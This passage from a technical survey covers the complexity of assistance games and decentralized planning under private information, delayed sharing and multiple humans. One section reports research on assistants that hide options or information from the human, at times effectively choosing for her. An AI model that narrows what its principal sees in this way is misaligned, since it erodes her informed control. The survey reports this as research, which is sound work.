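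Because of this gap, what the players commonly believe about θ depends on their plan as well as on what has happened. Suppose there is a spoon on the counter in the six-dish game. If the plan is for the human to use the spoon for dishes 1 to 3, the robot should now consider those three equally likely. If the plan is for her to use it for even-numbered dishes, the robot should instead consider dishes 2, 4 and 6 equally likely, even though the common information is the same.

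The coordinator can handle this because it chose the plan, and its problem stays manageable in size because θ is the only private information. The reduction to a POMDP therefore depends on private information being small and fixed, and it doesn't use partial nesting.

A team can also have the opposite combination, a partially nested structure with very large prescriptions. If several people watch the weather for a month without sharing what they see, and each then takes a single action, no one's action affects what anyone else observes, so the structure is partially nested. But the number of possible private histories for each person grows exponentially with the number of observations, and a prescription needs an entry for every one.

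### Beliefs that don't depend on the plan

Planning is simpler if the common belief depends only on the common information, because a computer can then calculate the belief for each common history once, whichever policies produced it. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* calls this condition strategy independence. Formally, if two joint policies could both lead to the common information c, then each combination of state and private information must have the same probability given c under both policies.

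Liu and colleagues connected this property to nesting by proving that, under some further conditions on what agents observe and share, strictly quasi-classical structures have strategy-independent beliefs. Intuitively, if everyone knows what an action was based on, seeing the action reveals nothing new. They also proved that if beliefs are strategy-independent and agents never forget what they have seen and done, the structure must be strictly quasi-classical, apart from events of probability zero. Players in an assistance game never forget anything and their structure isn't nested, so their common belief must depend on the plan, as it does in the six-dish game.

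Strategy independence alone doesn't make planning fast, because there can still be too many common histories. If agents remember everything, the number of common histories times the number of private ones grows exponentially. With four joint actions and four joint observations per step, this product is at least 16¹⁹, or about 7.6 × 10²², by the twentieth step.

The paper by Liu and Zhang from 2023 deals with this by discarding old common information. Doing so is safe if recent observations are informative enough, which the authors express as γ-observability. If b and b′ are two beliefs about the state, and Oᵀb and Oᵀb′ are the probabilities they imply for the agents' combined observations, then

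‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. A sensor that shows the true state with probability γ and a random state otherwise meets this condition. New readings from such a sensor soon outweigh old ones, so agents who start with different beliefs but see the same readings end up with similar beliefs.

With γ-observability and a suitable pattern of information sharing, a computer can find an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain much by changing only its own policy. Quasi-polynomial functions, such as n^(log n), grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. If either the sharing or the observability is missing, finding an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard.

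The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest when sensors are poor. The version for agents who have to learn the model takes time (A · O) raised to a power proportional to

γ⁻⁴ · log(S · h · O / (γε)),

where A and O are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations, S is the number of states, h is the horizon and ε is the permitted error. With γ = 0.1, the factor γ⁻⁴ alone is 10,000.

Finding the best plan for a team, rather than an equilibrium, requires one more condition. At each step the planner has to choose all the agents' prescriptions together, which is NP-hard even for two agents. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* gives three situations in which this step takes polynomial time:

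- Only one agent affects the state at each step, the other agents' actions stay private, and the reward is a sum of separate terms for each agent.
- The agents form a chain in which each knows all the private information of those below it.
- The state, observations, rewards and relevant beliefs all split into independent parts, one per agent.

An assistance game has the chain, since the human knows everything the robot knows. But the chain doesn't make the step easy here, because the next belief depends on the human's prescription.

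### Deciding what to share

So far the pattern of sharing has been fixed, but Liu and colleagues let the agents choose some of what they share. At each step, some information, called the baseline, may be shared automatically. The agents then decide what else to share, incur a penalty for sharing it, and act. The question is whether this extra communication can make a hard problem easy.

Communication can't make a team problem tractable if the information structure without it is non-classical and messages carry a large penalty. In the hardness proof, one agent faces an ordinary POMDP with poor observations. Two others see the state much better, but the penalty for sharing anything exceeds the total reward the team could ever get. They therefore send no messages, and the first agent has to solve its POMDP alone.

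Even with a partially nested baseline, communication can break the nesting. Liu and colleagues therefore add three conditions to the requirement that the baseline be partially nested. They show that the problem can be hard if any one of these four conditions fails while the agents' combined observations remain informative:

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The baseline is partially nested | PSPACE-hard |
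| Agents decide what to share using only common information | NP-hard |
| Agents don't keep or share past actions that had no effect on the state | NP-hard |
| Without any one agent, the others' combined observations still distinguish every two beliefs about the state | PSPACE-hard |

When all four conditions hold, the agents can communicate without breaking the nesting. If the agents' joint observations also meet γ-observability and the planner can solve each step in polynomial time, it can find a nearly optimal plan in quasi-polynomial time for eight patterns of information sharing. In several of these patterns, agents share their observations but not all of their actions, and beliefs may depend on the plan. Liu and colleagues handle these cases by adding the missing actions to the common information. This doesn't improve the best plan, because the agents could have calculated those actions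 from what they already knew.

All eight patterns also limit what stays private, usually to the last few observations or actions. This matters because the running time is polynomial in the number of values the private information can take. Nesting deals with the separate problem of beliefs that depend on the plan, so the private information still needs to be small.

The researchers tested their learning algorithm on two small problems, with rewards scaled to between 0 and 1 per step. In the baseline, agents shared everything one step late. In the tiger problem with a horizon of ten, agents earned 3.31 with the baseline, 3.69 after costs when they could also share immediately for 0.01 per item, and 3.87 when all sharing was free. On a three-by-three grid, the figures were 0.73, 1.03 and 0.15. Free sharing can't reduce what the best plan earns, so the algorithm must have missed much better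 plans on the grid when sharing was free.

### Assistance with and without nesting

The standard assistance game satisfies γ-observability with γ = 1, because the human sees both the state and θ and so the players' combined observations reveal everything. It fails a different condition because θ stays private while the human's actions affect what the robot knows. It also fails the last condition in the table above, since without the human, nobody's observations directly distinguish one preference from another.

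The other two conditions on communication rule out common ways of teaching. One would require agents to forget actions that have no effect on the cooking, such as the one with the spoon. The other fails if the human's preference affects whether she mentions it, because her silence then also carries information, and the robot again has to know her plan to interpret it.

Some forms of assistance do have a partially nested structure. Suppose a human's preference changes from day to day, with probabilities that depend only on the previous day's preference. She and the robot each act once a day, at the same time, and every evening an app sends the robot a record of what she wanted. By the time her action can influence the robot's next decision, the robot knows everything she knew when she acted. This is one of the sharing patterns that the quasi-polynomial results cover.

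If both players also see the full state of the world, planning takes polynomial time. For each robot action, the planner can find the human's best action for each preference separately, because the robot will learn that day's preference in the evening whatever she does. But if the robot acts in the afternoon, after seeing what she did in the morning, the structure is non-classical again, because her action could signal a preference that the robot won't otherwise learn until the evening.

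Another example is a human and a robot looking for a leak in a building. Both know the goal, so the robot has nothing to learn about what the human wants, but neither can see the leak directly. The robot sends its readings to the human immediately, and her readings reach the robot one step later, along with a record of both players' actions. The quasi-polynomial results also cover this case if their combined sensor readings are informative enough.

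The Minecraft game has neither feature. The house plan stays private throughout, and almost every block the human places gives the robot information about it.

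## Which kinds of private information bring the hardness back?

An assistance game stays in PSPACE when the private information has a fixed size, whoever holds it, but can become as hard as a general Dec-POMDP when private information accumulates during play. The house plan in the Minecraft game has a fixed size, but real assistants and the people they help also learn new private facts as they work.

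The difference comes from how the coordinator uses memory. Its depth-first search can handle exponentially many common histories because it visits them one at a time, but it has to hold all the rows of a prescription at once. A table with a row for each θ fits in memory because the input already lists Θ, but a table with a row for each private history soon becomes too large.

### A robot with a secret of its own

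Suppose the robot knows something about itself that the human doesn't, such as how much it can lift. Call this fact κ, and suppose that it never changes and that the input lists the set K of its possible values. Both players still see every state and every action. The coordinator then faces the following problem:

- The hidden state is (s, θ, κ).
- The human's prescription is a table δᴴ: Θ → Aᴴ.
- The robot's prescription is a table δᴿ: K → Aᴿ, where before it was a single action.

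For each step, the search stores |Θ| + |K| rows and a weight for each of the |Θ| · |K| pairs of secrets. This storage is still polynomial, so the game stays in PSPACE. The same bound holds even if κ affects the outcomes of the robot's actions, so that each new state also gives the human evidence about κ.

In the six-dish game, suppose the robot has either all three kits in stock or only kits A and C, with equal probability. The human can keep using a spoon for dishes 1 to 3 and a fork for dishes 4 to 6. After a spoon, the robot prepares kit A in either case. After a fork, its prescription needs a separate row for each case, with kit B if it is in stock and kit C otherwise. The fully stocked robot always succeeds, and the robot with only kits A and C serves five of the six dishes, so the value is 11/12.

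The robot's secret, κ, does make planning harder. The human no longer knows everything the robot knows, so she can't predict its actions from its plan alone. A planner has to average over κ to find her best action for a given θ, and over a long game her side of the problem becomes a POMDP. Even the game in which both players act once, at the same time, which was easy with only one secret, is now NP-hard because it is the static team problem that Tsitsiklis and Athans studied. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that the sequential game was already NP-hard.

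### A preference that drifts

Now suppose the robot has no secret but the human's preference changes. Each day's preference θ′ depends on the previous day's θ through known probabilities D(θ′ | θ), and only the human observes it. After 20 days with six dishes, she could have had any of about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ sequences of preferences, so her private information seems to grow.

The human can forget every preference except her current one. The common history determines everything the robot will do, and her future preferences depend only on today's, so remembering what she wanted last Monday doesn't help her. The hidden state is (s, θₜ), where θₜ is her current preference, and her prescription has six rows, one for each dish she might want today. Nayyar and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which each controller sees its own changing local state, everyone sees all actions, and nobody needs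 a private memory.

The belief update gains a second stage. After the robot has ruled out some preferences, it allows for the drift:

b′(θ′) = Σ_θ b_δ(θ) · D(θ′ | θ).

Suppose that every night, with probability 0.3, the human picks a new dish at random from all six. After seeing a spoon, the robot gives dishes 1 to 3 a probability of 1/3 each. By the next morning, dishes 1 to 3 have a probability of about 0.28 each, and dishes 4 to 6 have 0.05 each. Beliefs are no longer the prior restricted to a subset of Θ, but the PSPACE search does not require them to be.

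The robot's private information can also change over time without bringing the hardness back, if it is unrelated to what the human wants, like a battery charge. The difficulty returns when the robot's private information is correlated with the human's. Suppose the robot privately overhears a hint each day about that day's preference. The human can't safely forget what she wanted on Monday, because it is evidence about what the robot heard on Monday, and so about what it will do today. The same problem arises in Mahajan and Mannan's two-device example when packet arrivals are correlated, and their method then gives no dynamic program for an infinite horizon.

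### When both players observe for themselves

Emmons and colleagues defined the partially observable assistance game (POAG) to cover private information of every kind. It extends the tuple of an assistance game with a set of observations for the human, a set for the robot, and the probability O(oᴴ, oᴿ | s′, aᴴ, aᴿ) of each pair. Neither player necessarily sees the state or the other's actions. The human still sees θ, and each player acts on its own history of observations and actions.

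Every POAG is a two-player Dec-POMDP, because θ can be treated as part of the state that only the human observes. Conversely, every two-player Dec-POMDP is a POAG in which one agent is the human, the other is the robot, and Θ has a single element. Finding an optimal policy pair is therefore NEXP-hard for POAGs, as it is for two-player Dec-POMDPs.

This hardness comes from private observations that accumulate, like the digits of the squares in the tiling game. It doesn't come from uncertainty about preferences, because θ has only one possible value, so the robot knows exactly what the human wants from the start.

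A fixed secret could make the game just as hard if the input described it in compressed form. If the game drew both squares at the start and showed each player one in full, it could encode the tiling puzzle in a single step, provided the rule for the rewards was equally compact. Fixed secrets don't bring the hardness back here only because the input has to list their possible values.

### Assistants that hide things

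Emmons and colleagues mainly studied whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever interfere with what she sees, rather than complexity. They call an action interfering if it gives her a less informative view than another action with the same effects and rewards. Even when the human plays optimally, an assistant with private information may need such actions, unlike one without it.

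In one example, a human asks for a list of ten versions of a software package, some of which are available, so that she can install one. Only the assistant knows which versions work with her other software. It can only remove entries from the list, and its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. Each removal on its own destroys information, but if the human knows the assistant's policy, she can tell from the shortened list which versions work.

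Some games require interfering actions, but the paper proves that every game has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't make the human less informed than another policy with the same effects would. If the assistant can freely tell her what it knows, it doesn't need interfering actions.

When the human always picks whatever is best for her immediately, an assistant may have a different motive, which is to learn her preferences. It may make two similar computers look very different to find out which kind she prefers. She could have signalled this preference by choosing between the similar ones, but only under a convention that people are unlikely to adopt.

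The researchers also simulated a human choosing among five products, some of which the assistant could hide. When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the average reward. Hiding products became more beneficial as the assistant's private information increased. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, effectively choosing for her.

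These games last only two moves, and their optimal policies are easy to find. Emmons and colleagues note that the motive to interfere is separate from the difficulty of planning.

### Files that only the robot reads

Suppose a software assistant reads a new document at every step, and the human sees everything the assistant does but none of the documents. If the documents together have only fifty possible contents, all listed in the input, this is the case of κ again. But forty documents that each settle an independent yes-or-no question together have about 1.1 trillion possible contents. Seeing the assistant's actions doesn't stop this growth. Nayyar and colleagues describe a structure in which controllers share their actions but not their observations, and their private memories keep getting longer.

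The human has no growing information of her own here, which might seem to make planning easier. In the worst case it doesn't. The tiling game can be adapted as follows, with m tile types numbered from 0:

1. The robot privately reads the digits of a random square, and then a random number r from 0 to m − 1.
2. It chooses a tile type for its square, adds r (starting again from 0 after m − 1), and displays the result.
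3. The game draws a second square in public, and the human names a tile type for it.
4. The robot repeats the digits of both squares so that the game can check how they are related. As in the 2002 proof, a randomly chosen stored digit of each square guards against lying. Here neither player sees which digit it is.

As before, the players lose a point if their tile types fail a check. If the puzzle has a solution, they can agree on it in advance and never lose, as long as the human ignores the display.

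Now suppose they never lose. When the two squares are the same, the human has to name the robot's tile type, although she sees only the displayed number. Two values of r therefore can't lead to the same display for a given square, because they would mean different tile types and she would give the same answer to both. Each of the m numbers must then be a possible display for every square, so the human's answers to any one number, such as 0, across all the squares pass every check and solve the puzzle.

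The robot's growing private history is therefore enough to make this game NEXP-hard, even though the human has no private information and sees every action the robot takes.

### Actions that the robot misreads

In another realistic case, the robot's camera mistakes a spoon for a fork, or a fork for a spoon, 10% of the time, and the human can't see what it recorded. If she puts down an object ten times, the robot could have recorded any of 1,024 sequences. She has to decide whether to repeat herself without knowing how sure the robot is.

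Such a history may have a short summary. If she puts down the same object every time, only the number of spoons the robot recorded matters, and that number has just eleven possible values. But over a long task in which her signals mean different things at different times, the robot's belief can depend on the whole history.

The human's memory of her true actions causes no such growth. If the players agree on a deterministic policy, her actions follow from θ and what both players have seen. Only the robot's recordings accumulate. They are enough to make the PSPACE argument fail, but the theorem about POAGs doesn't show that this narrower game is NEXP-hard, because the tiling games need private facts that also affect the state, and a camera error directly affects only what the robot records.

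If the robot repeats back what it recorded, its recordings become common information, and the human's table again needs only one row for each θ.

### A human who is still learning what she likes

The standard game assumes that the human knows θ exactly from the first step. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who has to learn θ from experience. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown average payouts. In each round, the human suggests an arm and the robot decides which one to pull. She then sees the reward, but the robot sees only her suggestions and its own pulls.

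After 50 rounds, her private history is one of 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) possible lists of wins and losses. But both players know which arms the robot pulled, so if each arm produces wins independently at a fixed rate, she needs to remember only the number of wins on each. With four arms and the pulls spread evenly, there are 13 · 13 · 14 · 14 = 33,124 possible sets of totals. For a fixed number of arms, this number grows only polynomially with the horizon, so the coordinator's tables stay small enough for the PSPACE argument to work. With 50 arms pulled once each, counting wins per arm doesn't reduce the number of possibilities, which is again 2⁵⁰.

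Chan and colleagues gave the human a fixed way of learning instead of searching for the best pair of policies. The robot then faces a POMDP whose hidden state consists of θ and the human's internal state. Their main finding was that people who learn well on their own are not always the easiest to help.

In a simple strategy called "win-stay, lose-shift", the human suggests the last arm again after a win and a different one after a loss. If she played this way without the robot, she would never stop wasting pulls on bad arms. But the robot can always infer from her suggestion whether the last pull won, so her private experience becomes common information one step later. The robot can then do as well as a player who sees the rewards directly.

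In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this team collected an average of 3.5 less reward than it would have by always pulling the best arm. The best unassisted strategy fell short by 3.2, and the researchers attribute the gap between the two to their approximate training method. When the robot wrongly assumed that the human already knew her preferences and made only occasional mistakes, the shortfall doubled.

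The paper also gives a lower limit on how much she has to communicate. If there are N equally likely candidates for the best arm and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most f, her suggestions must carry at least (1 − f) · log₂N − 1 bits of information about which is best. With 16 arms and f = 0.1, that is 2.6 bits. In the researchers' simulations, strategies that conveyed more information in the first five rounds tended to have smaller losses (a correlation of −0.82).

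A suggestion carries no penalty in this model, because the robot can override it. When the researchers made the two players take turns, each suggestion became a real pull, and win-stay, lose-shift became less attractive. They used only simple strategies, so how well the results apply to real people is unknown. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) made the rewards observable to help a robot correct for a human's aversion to risk, so her experience is no longer private.

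### Sharing with a delay

Between sharing everything and sharing nothing lies delayed sharing, in which each observation becomes common information after d steps. Suppose both players see all actions immediately and each makes one private binary observation per step. A player's private information is then its last d observations, so a prescription needs 2ᵈ rows. With two actions, the numbers are:

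| Delay d | Rows per prescription | Possible prescriptions per player | Combinations of both players' private observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | about 1 million |

If the human also has a private θ, her table needs |Θ| times as many rows.

For any fixed delay, the number of rows is polynomial in the size of the input, so the problem stays in PSPACE. If the delay can grow as any fixed power of the input's size, however small, the full hardness returns. This is because we can pad the description of a hard game without sharing with unused states until the delay exceeds the number of steps, so that nothing becomes common before the game ends.

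A one-step delay also has an advantage over longer ones. Leaving θ aside, by the time one player's action can affect what the other sees, the other knows everything the action was based on. This makes the structure strictly quasi-classical in Liu and colleagues' sense, so the common belief doesn't depend on the players' plan. With a two-step delay, an action can have an effect while the information it was based on is still private.

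Witsenhausen once asserted a general form for optimal rules under delayed sharing, but Varaiya and Walrand showed by example that rules of this form can be suboptimal. Their example, which *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) works through, has three steps, a two-step delay and only two real decisions, one by each member of the team. Nayyar and colleagues' method avoids the mistake because the coordinator's belief covers the observations and actions not yet shared, as well as the state of the world.

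Players can also share their notes at intervals. If a human and a robot exchange all their notes at the end of every seventh day, each prescription grows from 2 rows on the first day to 128 on the seventh, then returns to 2 on the eighth.

Private information also stops growing if the players forget older observations and actions. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) points out that agents typically don't remember everything and don't always have common information to plan with. Suppose two players share nothing, but each remembers only a fixed number of recent observations and actions. Each player's policy is then one short table per step, and a computer can check a proposed pair of policies in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. Planning is easier partly because limited memory restricts the strategies the players can use.

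### Showing the human everything

If the assistant shows the human each document as it reads it, the documents become common information. The only private information left is the human's θ, and the game returns to PSPACE. This one-way disclosure is enough if the human either makes no private observations or sees the full state. Otherwise both must disclose what they observe, because the game with the files is just as hard when the human reads them instead of the assistant.

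Emmons and colleagues warn that communication takes the human's time and effort, and that she may not understand what she is told. One of their examples is a model that could take in two million tokens (pieces of words) at once, about as much text as 16 novels and more than anyone could read to supervise one task.

A human who skims also undermines the calculation. The coordinator's method treats everything the robot displays as known to both players. If she reads only some of it, the robot doesn't know which parts, and her memory of what she has read becomes a new private history. With ten reports an hour, she could have read any of 1,024 possible sets of reports after one hour, and any of about a million after two.

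Shorter reports avoid this if she reliably reads them, but they leave the details private to the robot. The robot could ignore those details and act only on what it has reported. Its prescription would shrink to a single action, and planning would again be no harder than in a POMDP, but the team would lose any benefit from using the unreported details.

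## What if there is no agreed plan, or more than one human?

The coordinator's calculation produces a pair of policies, and the value it computes is correct only if both players follow them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real human to follow a policy, and they distinguish finding an optimal pair from solving the game. A real robot also has to handle uncertainty about its partner's strategy. Assumption 6 removes that uncertainty. Without it, players can fail even in a game small enough for a computer to find an optimal pair instantly.

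### Two codes that work equally well

In the six-dish game, the human can use a spoon for dishes 1 to 3 and a fork for dishes 4 to 6, or the other way round. Either code always succeeds if the robot uses it too. Suppose each player picks a code by tossing a coin. Half the time the codes match and the meal succeeds. The rest of the time the robot prepares kit B for someone who wants dish 1, 2 or 3, and kit A for someone who wants dish 4, 5 or 6, so the meal fails. The success rate is therefore 1/2, which is worse than the 2/3 the robot gets by ignoring the human and preparing kit C. The robot should act on a code only if it is more than 2/3 confident that she is using it.

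More computing power doesn't help, because nothing in the game's tables favours one code over the other. A tie-breaking rule would help, such as using the first object on the list for the lowest-numbered dishes, but the players would have to agree on it.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on a game with the same problem. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off, remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Removing the wall subtracts 5 from the reward, while using the light subtracts nothing. A correct guess earns 10, a wrong one loses 10, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5. If both players use the same code for the light, they earn 10, whether "on" means cat or dog. If each chooses a code at random, they average 0. Without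 an agreement, removing the wall is best because it guarantees 5.

In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" for a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. In its reasoning, each model called its own code the usual or natural one. Telling the models they were playing with an identical copy made some of them worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but after being told this it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Newer models were not reliably better. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. When Hayler and colleagues gave all the models the same written principles for coordinating with strangers, they consistently took the safe 5.

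Players can therefore agree on how to choose a code without agreeing on the code. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do this by starting from what the human would do alone. In their block-building example, only one code earns the maximum reward, because a human who wants the low shape has to place her block at the side. Both players can work this out separately if each knows that the other reasons the same way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the result to a Schelling focal point, an option that stands out to everyone, such as noon for a meeting time. Their method can't pick out a code in the six-dish game, because a human acting alone has no reason to prefer a spoon to a fork.

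### Learning to coordinate over many rounds

Players who meet repeatedly can also learn to coordinate. In each round t of the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the human sees her preference θₜ and acts, the robot sees her action and responds, and both then see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The rewards give the robot evidence about whether it is interpreting her actions correctly, evidence it doesn't get in the standard assistance game. The sequence of preferences can be anything, as long as it doesn't depend on what the players do.

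The researchers measure success by α-assistance regret. Over T rounds, this is

α · max over (πᴴ, πᴿ) of Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ rₜ,

where rₜ is the reward the players actually get in round t. The first term is a share α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, chosen with hindsight. The researchers set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, because polynomial-time algorithms can't guarantee a larger share unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm.

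If both players use suitable learning algorithms, their regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round then shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a way to encode robot policies as sequences of human actions, the rate improves to √T, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. It is not known whether players can reach that rate without the shared encoding.

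Low regret doesn't prove that the players have learned a code. Suppose each of the six dishes comes up 100 times in 600 rounds. The best pair earns 600, and regret is measured against 63% of that, about 379. A robot that always prepares kit C earns 400, so its regret is negative.

The guarantees also take many rounds to become useful. With ten actions per player, the slower bound over T rounds is at least 100 · T^(3/4) if its hidden constant is 1. Players can't lose more than 1 per round anyway, so this bound adds no information in the first hundred million rounds. The researchers note that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

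### A steady human and an adaptable robot

In these algorithms, the human privately runs a planner that uses her past preferences to pick a pair of policies, one for each player. She then follows her policy. The robot can't run the same planner because it doesn't know her past preferences, so it has to learn its own policy from the rewards.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that the players' regret is at most the sum of three terms:

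- the regret the planner would have if it controlled both players;
- the robot's tracking regret, which is how much it loses compared with a robot that knows the best policy for each stretch between the planner's changes;
- a small allowance for the chance that the planner changes its mind unusually often.

The human should therefore change her policy rarely, and the robot should adapt quickly when she does. As in the single-round method, the planner draws its policies at random from a set of weights. These weights often stay the same from one round to the next, and the planner reuses the same random numbers for every draw, so the policy can change only when the weights do. With high probability, the number of policy changes in T rounds grows only about as fast as √T.

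The robot keeps a separate learner for each human action. When it sees a spoon, the spoon learner picks a kit and then updates on the reward, while the fork learner doesn't change. If the planner changes its policies S times, the robot's tracking regret is roughly proportional to √(T · S). When S is √T, this becomes √(T · √T) = T^(3/4).

The robot needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it sees, but the human has to know the reward for every pair of actions under every preference and follow the planner's choices. The theorem doesn't cover people who choose their actions in some other way, so it relaxes assumption 6 mainly for the robot.

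With a shared encoding, the human can announce each change, so the robot doesn't have to discover it and relearn. The two players also share a random string of actions, which the human plays as an alarm before spelling out the robot's new policy. If each player has ten actions and the game lasts a million rounds, a 12-action alarm keeps the chance of her ever playing it by accident to at most one in a million. Spelling out one of the 10¹⁰ possible robot policies takes another ten actions, so each change wastes 22 rounds.

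### Preferences that respond to the players

The guarantees fail if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing how the players have behaved so far. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider a game with N preferences, N − 1 signals for the human, and a reward of 1 whenever the robot names the right preference. They proved that for N ≥ 3, an adaptive adversary can force an expected regret of at least

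(N − 2)/(2N) · T,

measured against the whole optimum and not just 63% of it.

Suppose the human wants soup, salad or pasta and can signal only with a spoon or a fork. In hindsight, the best fixed pair of policies gives up on the dish that came up least often, so it succeeds in at least 2/3 of the rounds. During play, the adversary knows how likely each player is to use each policy but can't see their coin tosses. If the players would succeed with soup more than half the time, the robot must read one of the objects as soup more than half the time. If they would also succeed with salad more than half the time, it must read the other object as salad more than half the time. The robot then reads each object as pasta less than half the time, so the adversary picks pasta. Some dish therefore always has a success rate of at most 1/2, and the regret over T rounds is at least (2/3 − 1/2) · T = T/6.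 Over 600 rounds, the players average at most 300 successes, while the best fixed pair would have had at least 400.

The players fail here because they randomise separately. If they could roll a shared die that the adversary couldn't see, and use it each round to decide which dish to give up on, they would succeed 2/3 of the time whatever the adversary did.

The adversary can hold the players to a success rate of 1/2. With three preferences, the result doesn't rule out reaching 63% of the optimum, since 63% of 2/3 is only 0.42. With five or more preferences it does, because the best pair succeeds at least 4/5 of the time, and 63% of that is about 0.506.

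Real preferences are rarely adversarial, but they do change in response to events. Someone who had soup yesterday may not want it today, and the positive results don't cover this kind of change. They also don't cover long tasks under a single fixed preference or robots with private information. The model suits a robot that cooks a separate meal each day better than one that spends a month building a house.

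### Several humans with one goal

Suppose the players can again agree on a plan, but there are now n humans. They all want the same thing, such as the greatest total enjoyment, and each knows only her own preference θᵢ. The coordinator's hidden state is (s, θ₁, …, θₙ), which has |S| · |Θ₁| · … · |Θₙ| possible values. If each of ten people could prefer any one of six dishes, there are about 60 million combinations of preferences. The number of possible hidden states therefore grows exponentially with the number of humans, even though nobody has a reason to mislead anyone.

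The prescriptions grow much more slowly, because each human needs a table with only one row for each of her own preferences. Ten people need 60 rows in total. The coordinator's depth-first search can go through the combinations one at a time and recalculate each weight from the prior and the prescriptions and actions so far, so it doesn't have to store all the weights. The game therefore stays in PSPACE, as long as a computer can calculate the probabilities and rewards for any single combination in polynomial memory.

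The search may still take exponential time, and Malik and colleagues' shortcut no longer works. The shortcut relied on a human who could find her best action for each preference separately once she knew the robot's plan. With several humans, each one's best action also depends on what the others will do, which depends on preferences she can't see.

### Humans who want different things

If the humans have different rewards, the robot needs a way to weigh those rewards against one another. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise the sum of the humans' rewards while each human cares only about her own.

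Learning from several people's choices can go wrong even when everyone is honest. Suppose a robot watches people choose among several options for a while and then commits to one. If there is one human and she always picks her favourite, the robot loses nothing. With several humans, for some preferences its loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple case. One person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person ever chooses it.

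Both papers suggest a remedy in which the robot carries out a person's choice only if she hasn't made it before, so she chooses options in order of preference. The robot then learns how she ranks the options, but not how strongly she prefers one to another. With M options, the best possible total is at most about √(M log M) times what the robot achieves on average.

People may also have a reason to lie. Suppose Anna would get 5 from soup and 4 from salad, while Ben would get 2 from soup and 4 from salad. The robot should make salad, because the total is 8 for salad and 7 for soup. If Anna claims that soup is worth 9 to her, the robot makes soup. She gains 1 and Ben loses 2. An agreed plan doesn't prevent this, because Anna does better by breaking it.

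Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978, which assumes that people's preferences can take any form. If each human is to have a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do, the robot's method must be a random mixture of rules that each either allow only two possible outcomes or let one human decide alone.

Fickinger and colleagues showed that computational hardness doesn't stop a person from misleading the robot, at least when the robot uses a common learning method that matches its behaviour to the average of all the demonstrations. If one person spends 4 minutes of a demonstration tidying the kitchen, and a second wants the robot to spend 10, the second should spend 16 to bring the average to 10. In general, finding a useful lie is a least-squares problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, although the liar has to know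 what the others demonstrated.

A better protection is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. Let β be the weight people put on the results of their own actions, compared with the robot's. If rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, and β is greater than M, Fickinger and colleagues conclude that honesty is always best. When each player takes a single action, this holds because a dishonest action loses the person at least β and the robot's response can gain them at most M. Smaller weights also help. In a vote among three people on three options, the share of possible preferences that give a voter some reason to be strategic falls from a third when β = 0 to a ninth when β = 1.

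### Opposing teams

The robot in those games still tries to serve everyone. Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Competition Adds Complexity*, studied what happens when teams oppose each other. Their model is the partially observable stochastic game, which is a Dec-POMDP except that players can have different rewards. Their result holds under these conditions:

- There are two teams of equal size, with at least two players each.
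- The input lists the transitions, observations and rewards in tables, and the number of steps equals the length of the input.
- Each player follows a deterministic policy based on its own history of observations.
- The question is whether the first team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever the second team does.

This problem is complete for NEXPᴺᴾ, the class of problems that a NEXP computation can solve with a subroutine that solves any NP problem in a single step. This class contains NEXP and is probably larger, but nobody has proved that it is larger, and the two classes would be equal if P equalled NP.

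The proof uses a game with two tiling boards. Two players on the first team, who can't communicate, name tiles for the first board. Two players on the second team do the same for the second board, which must begin with the first board's last row. The first team wins if it tiles its own board correctly and leaves a last row that the second team can't continue from. A computer can decide whether the first team can win such a game by guessing that team's policies, which may be exponentially long, and then using the subroutine to check whether the second team has a reply that defeats them.

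Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open the cases of one player against one and one against many, so their theorem doesn't settle how hard the game is for a single human and a single robot with opposing rewards. The theorem does apply to two negotiators who each bring an assistant, if all four can make private observations throughout the talks.
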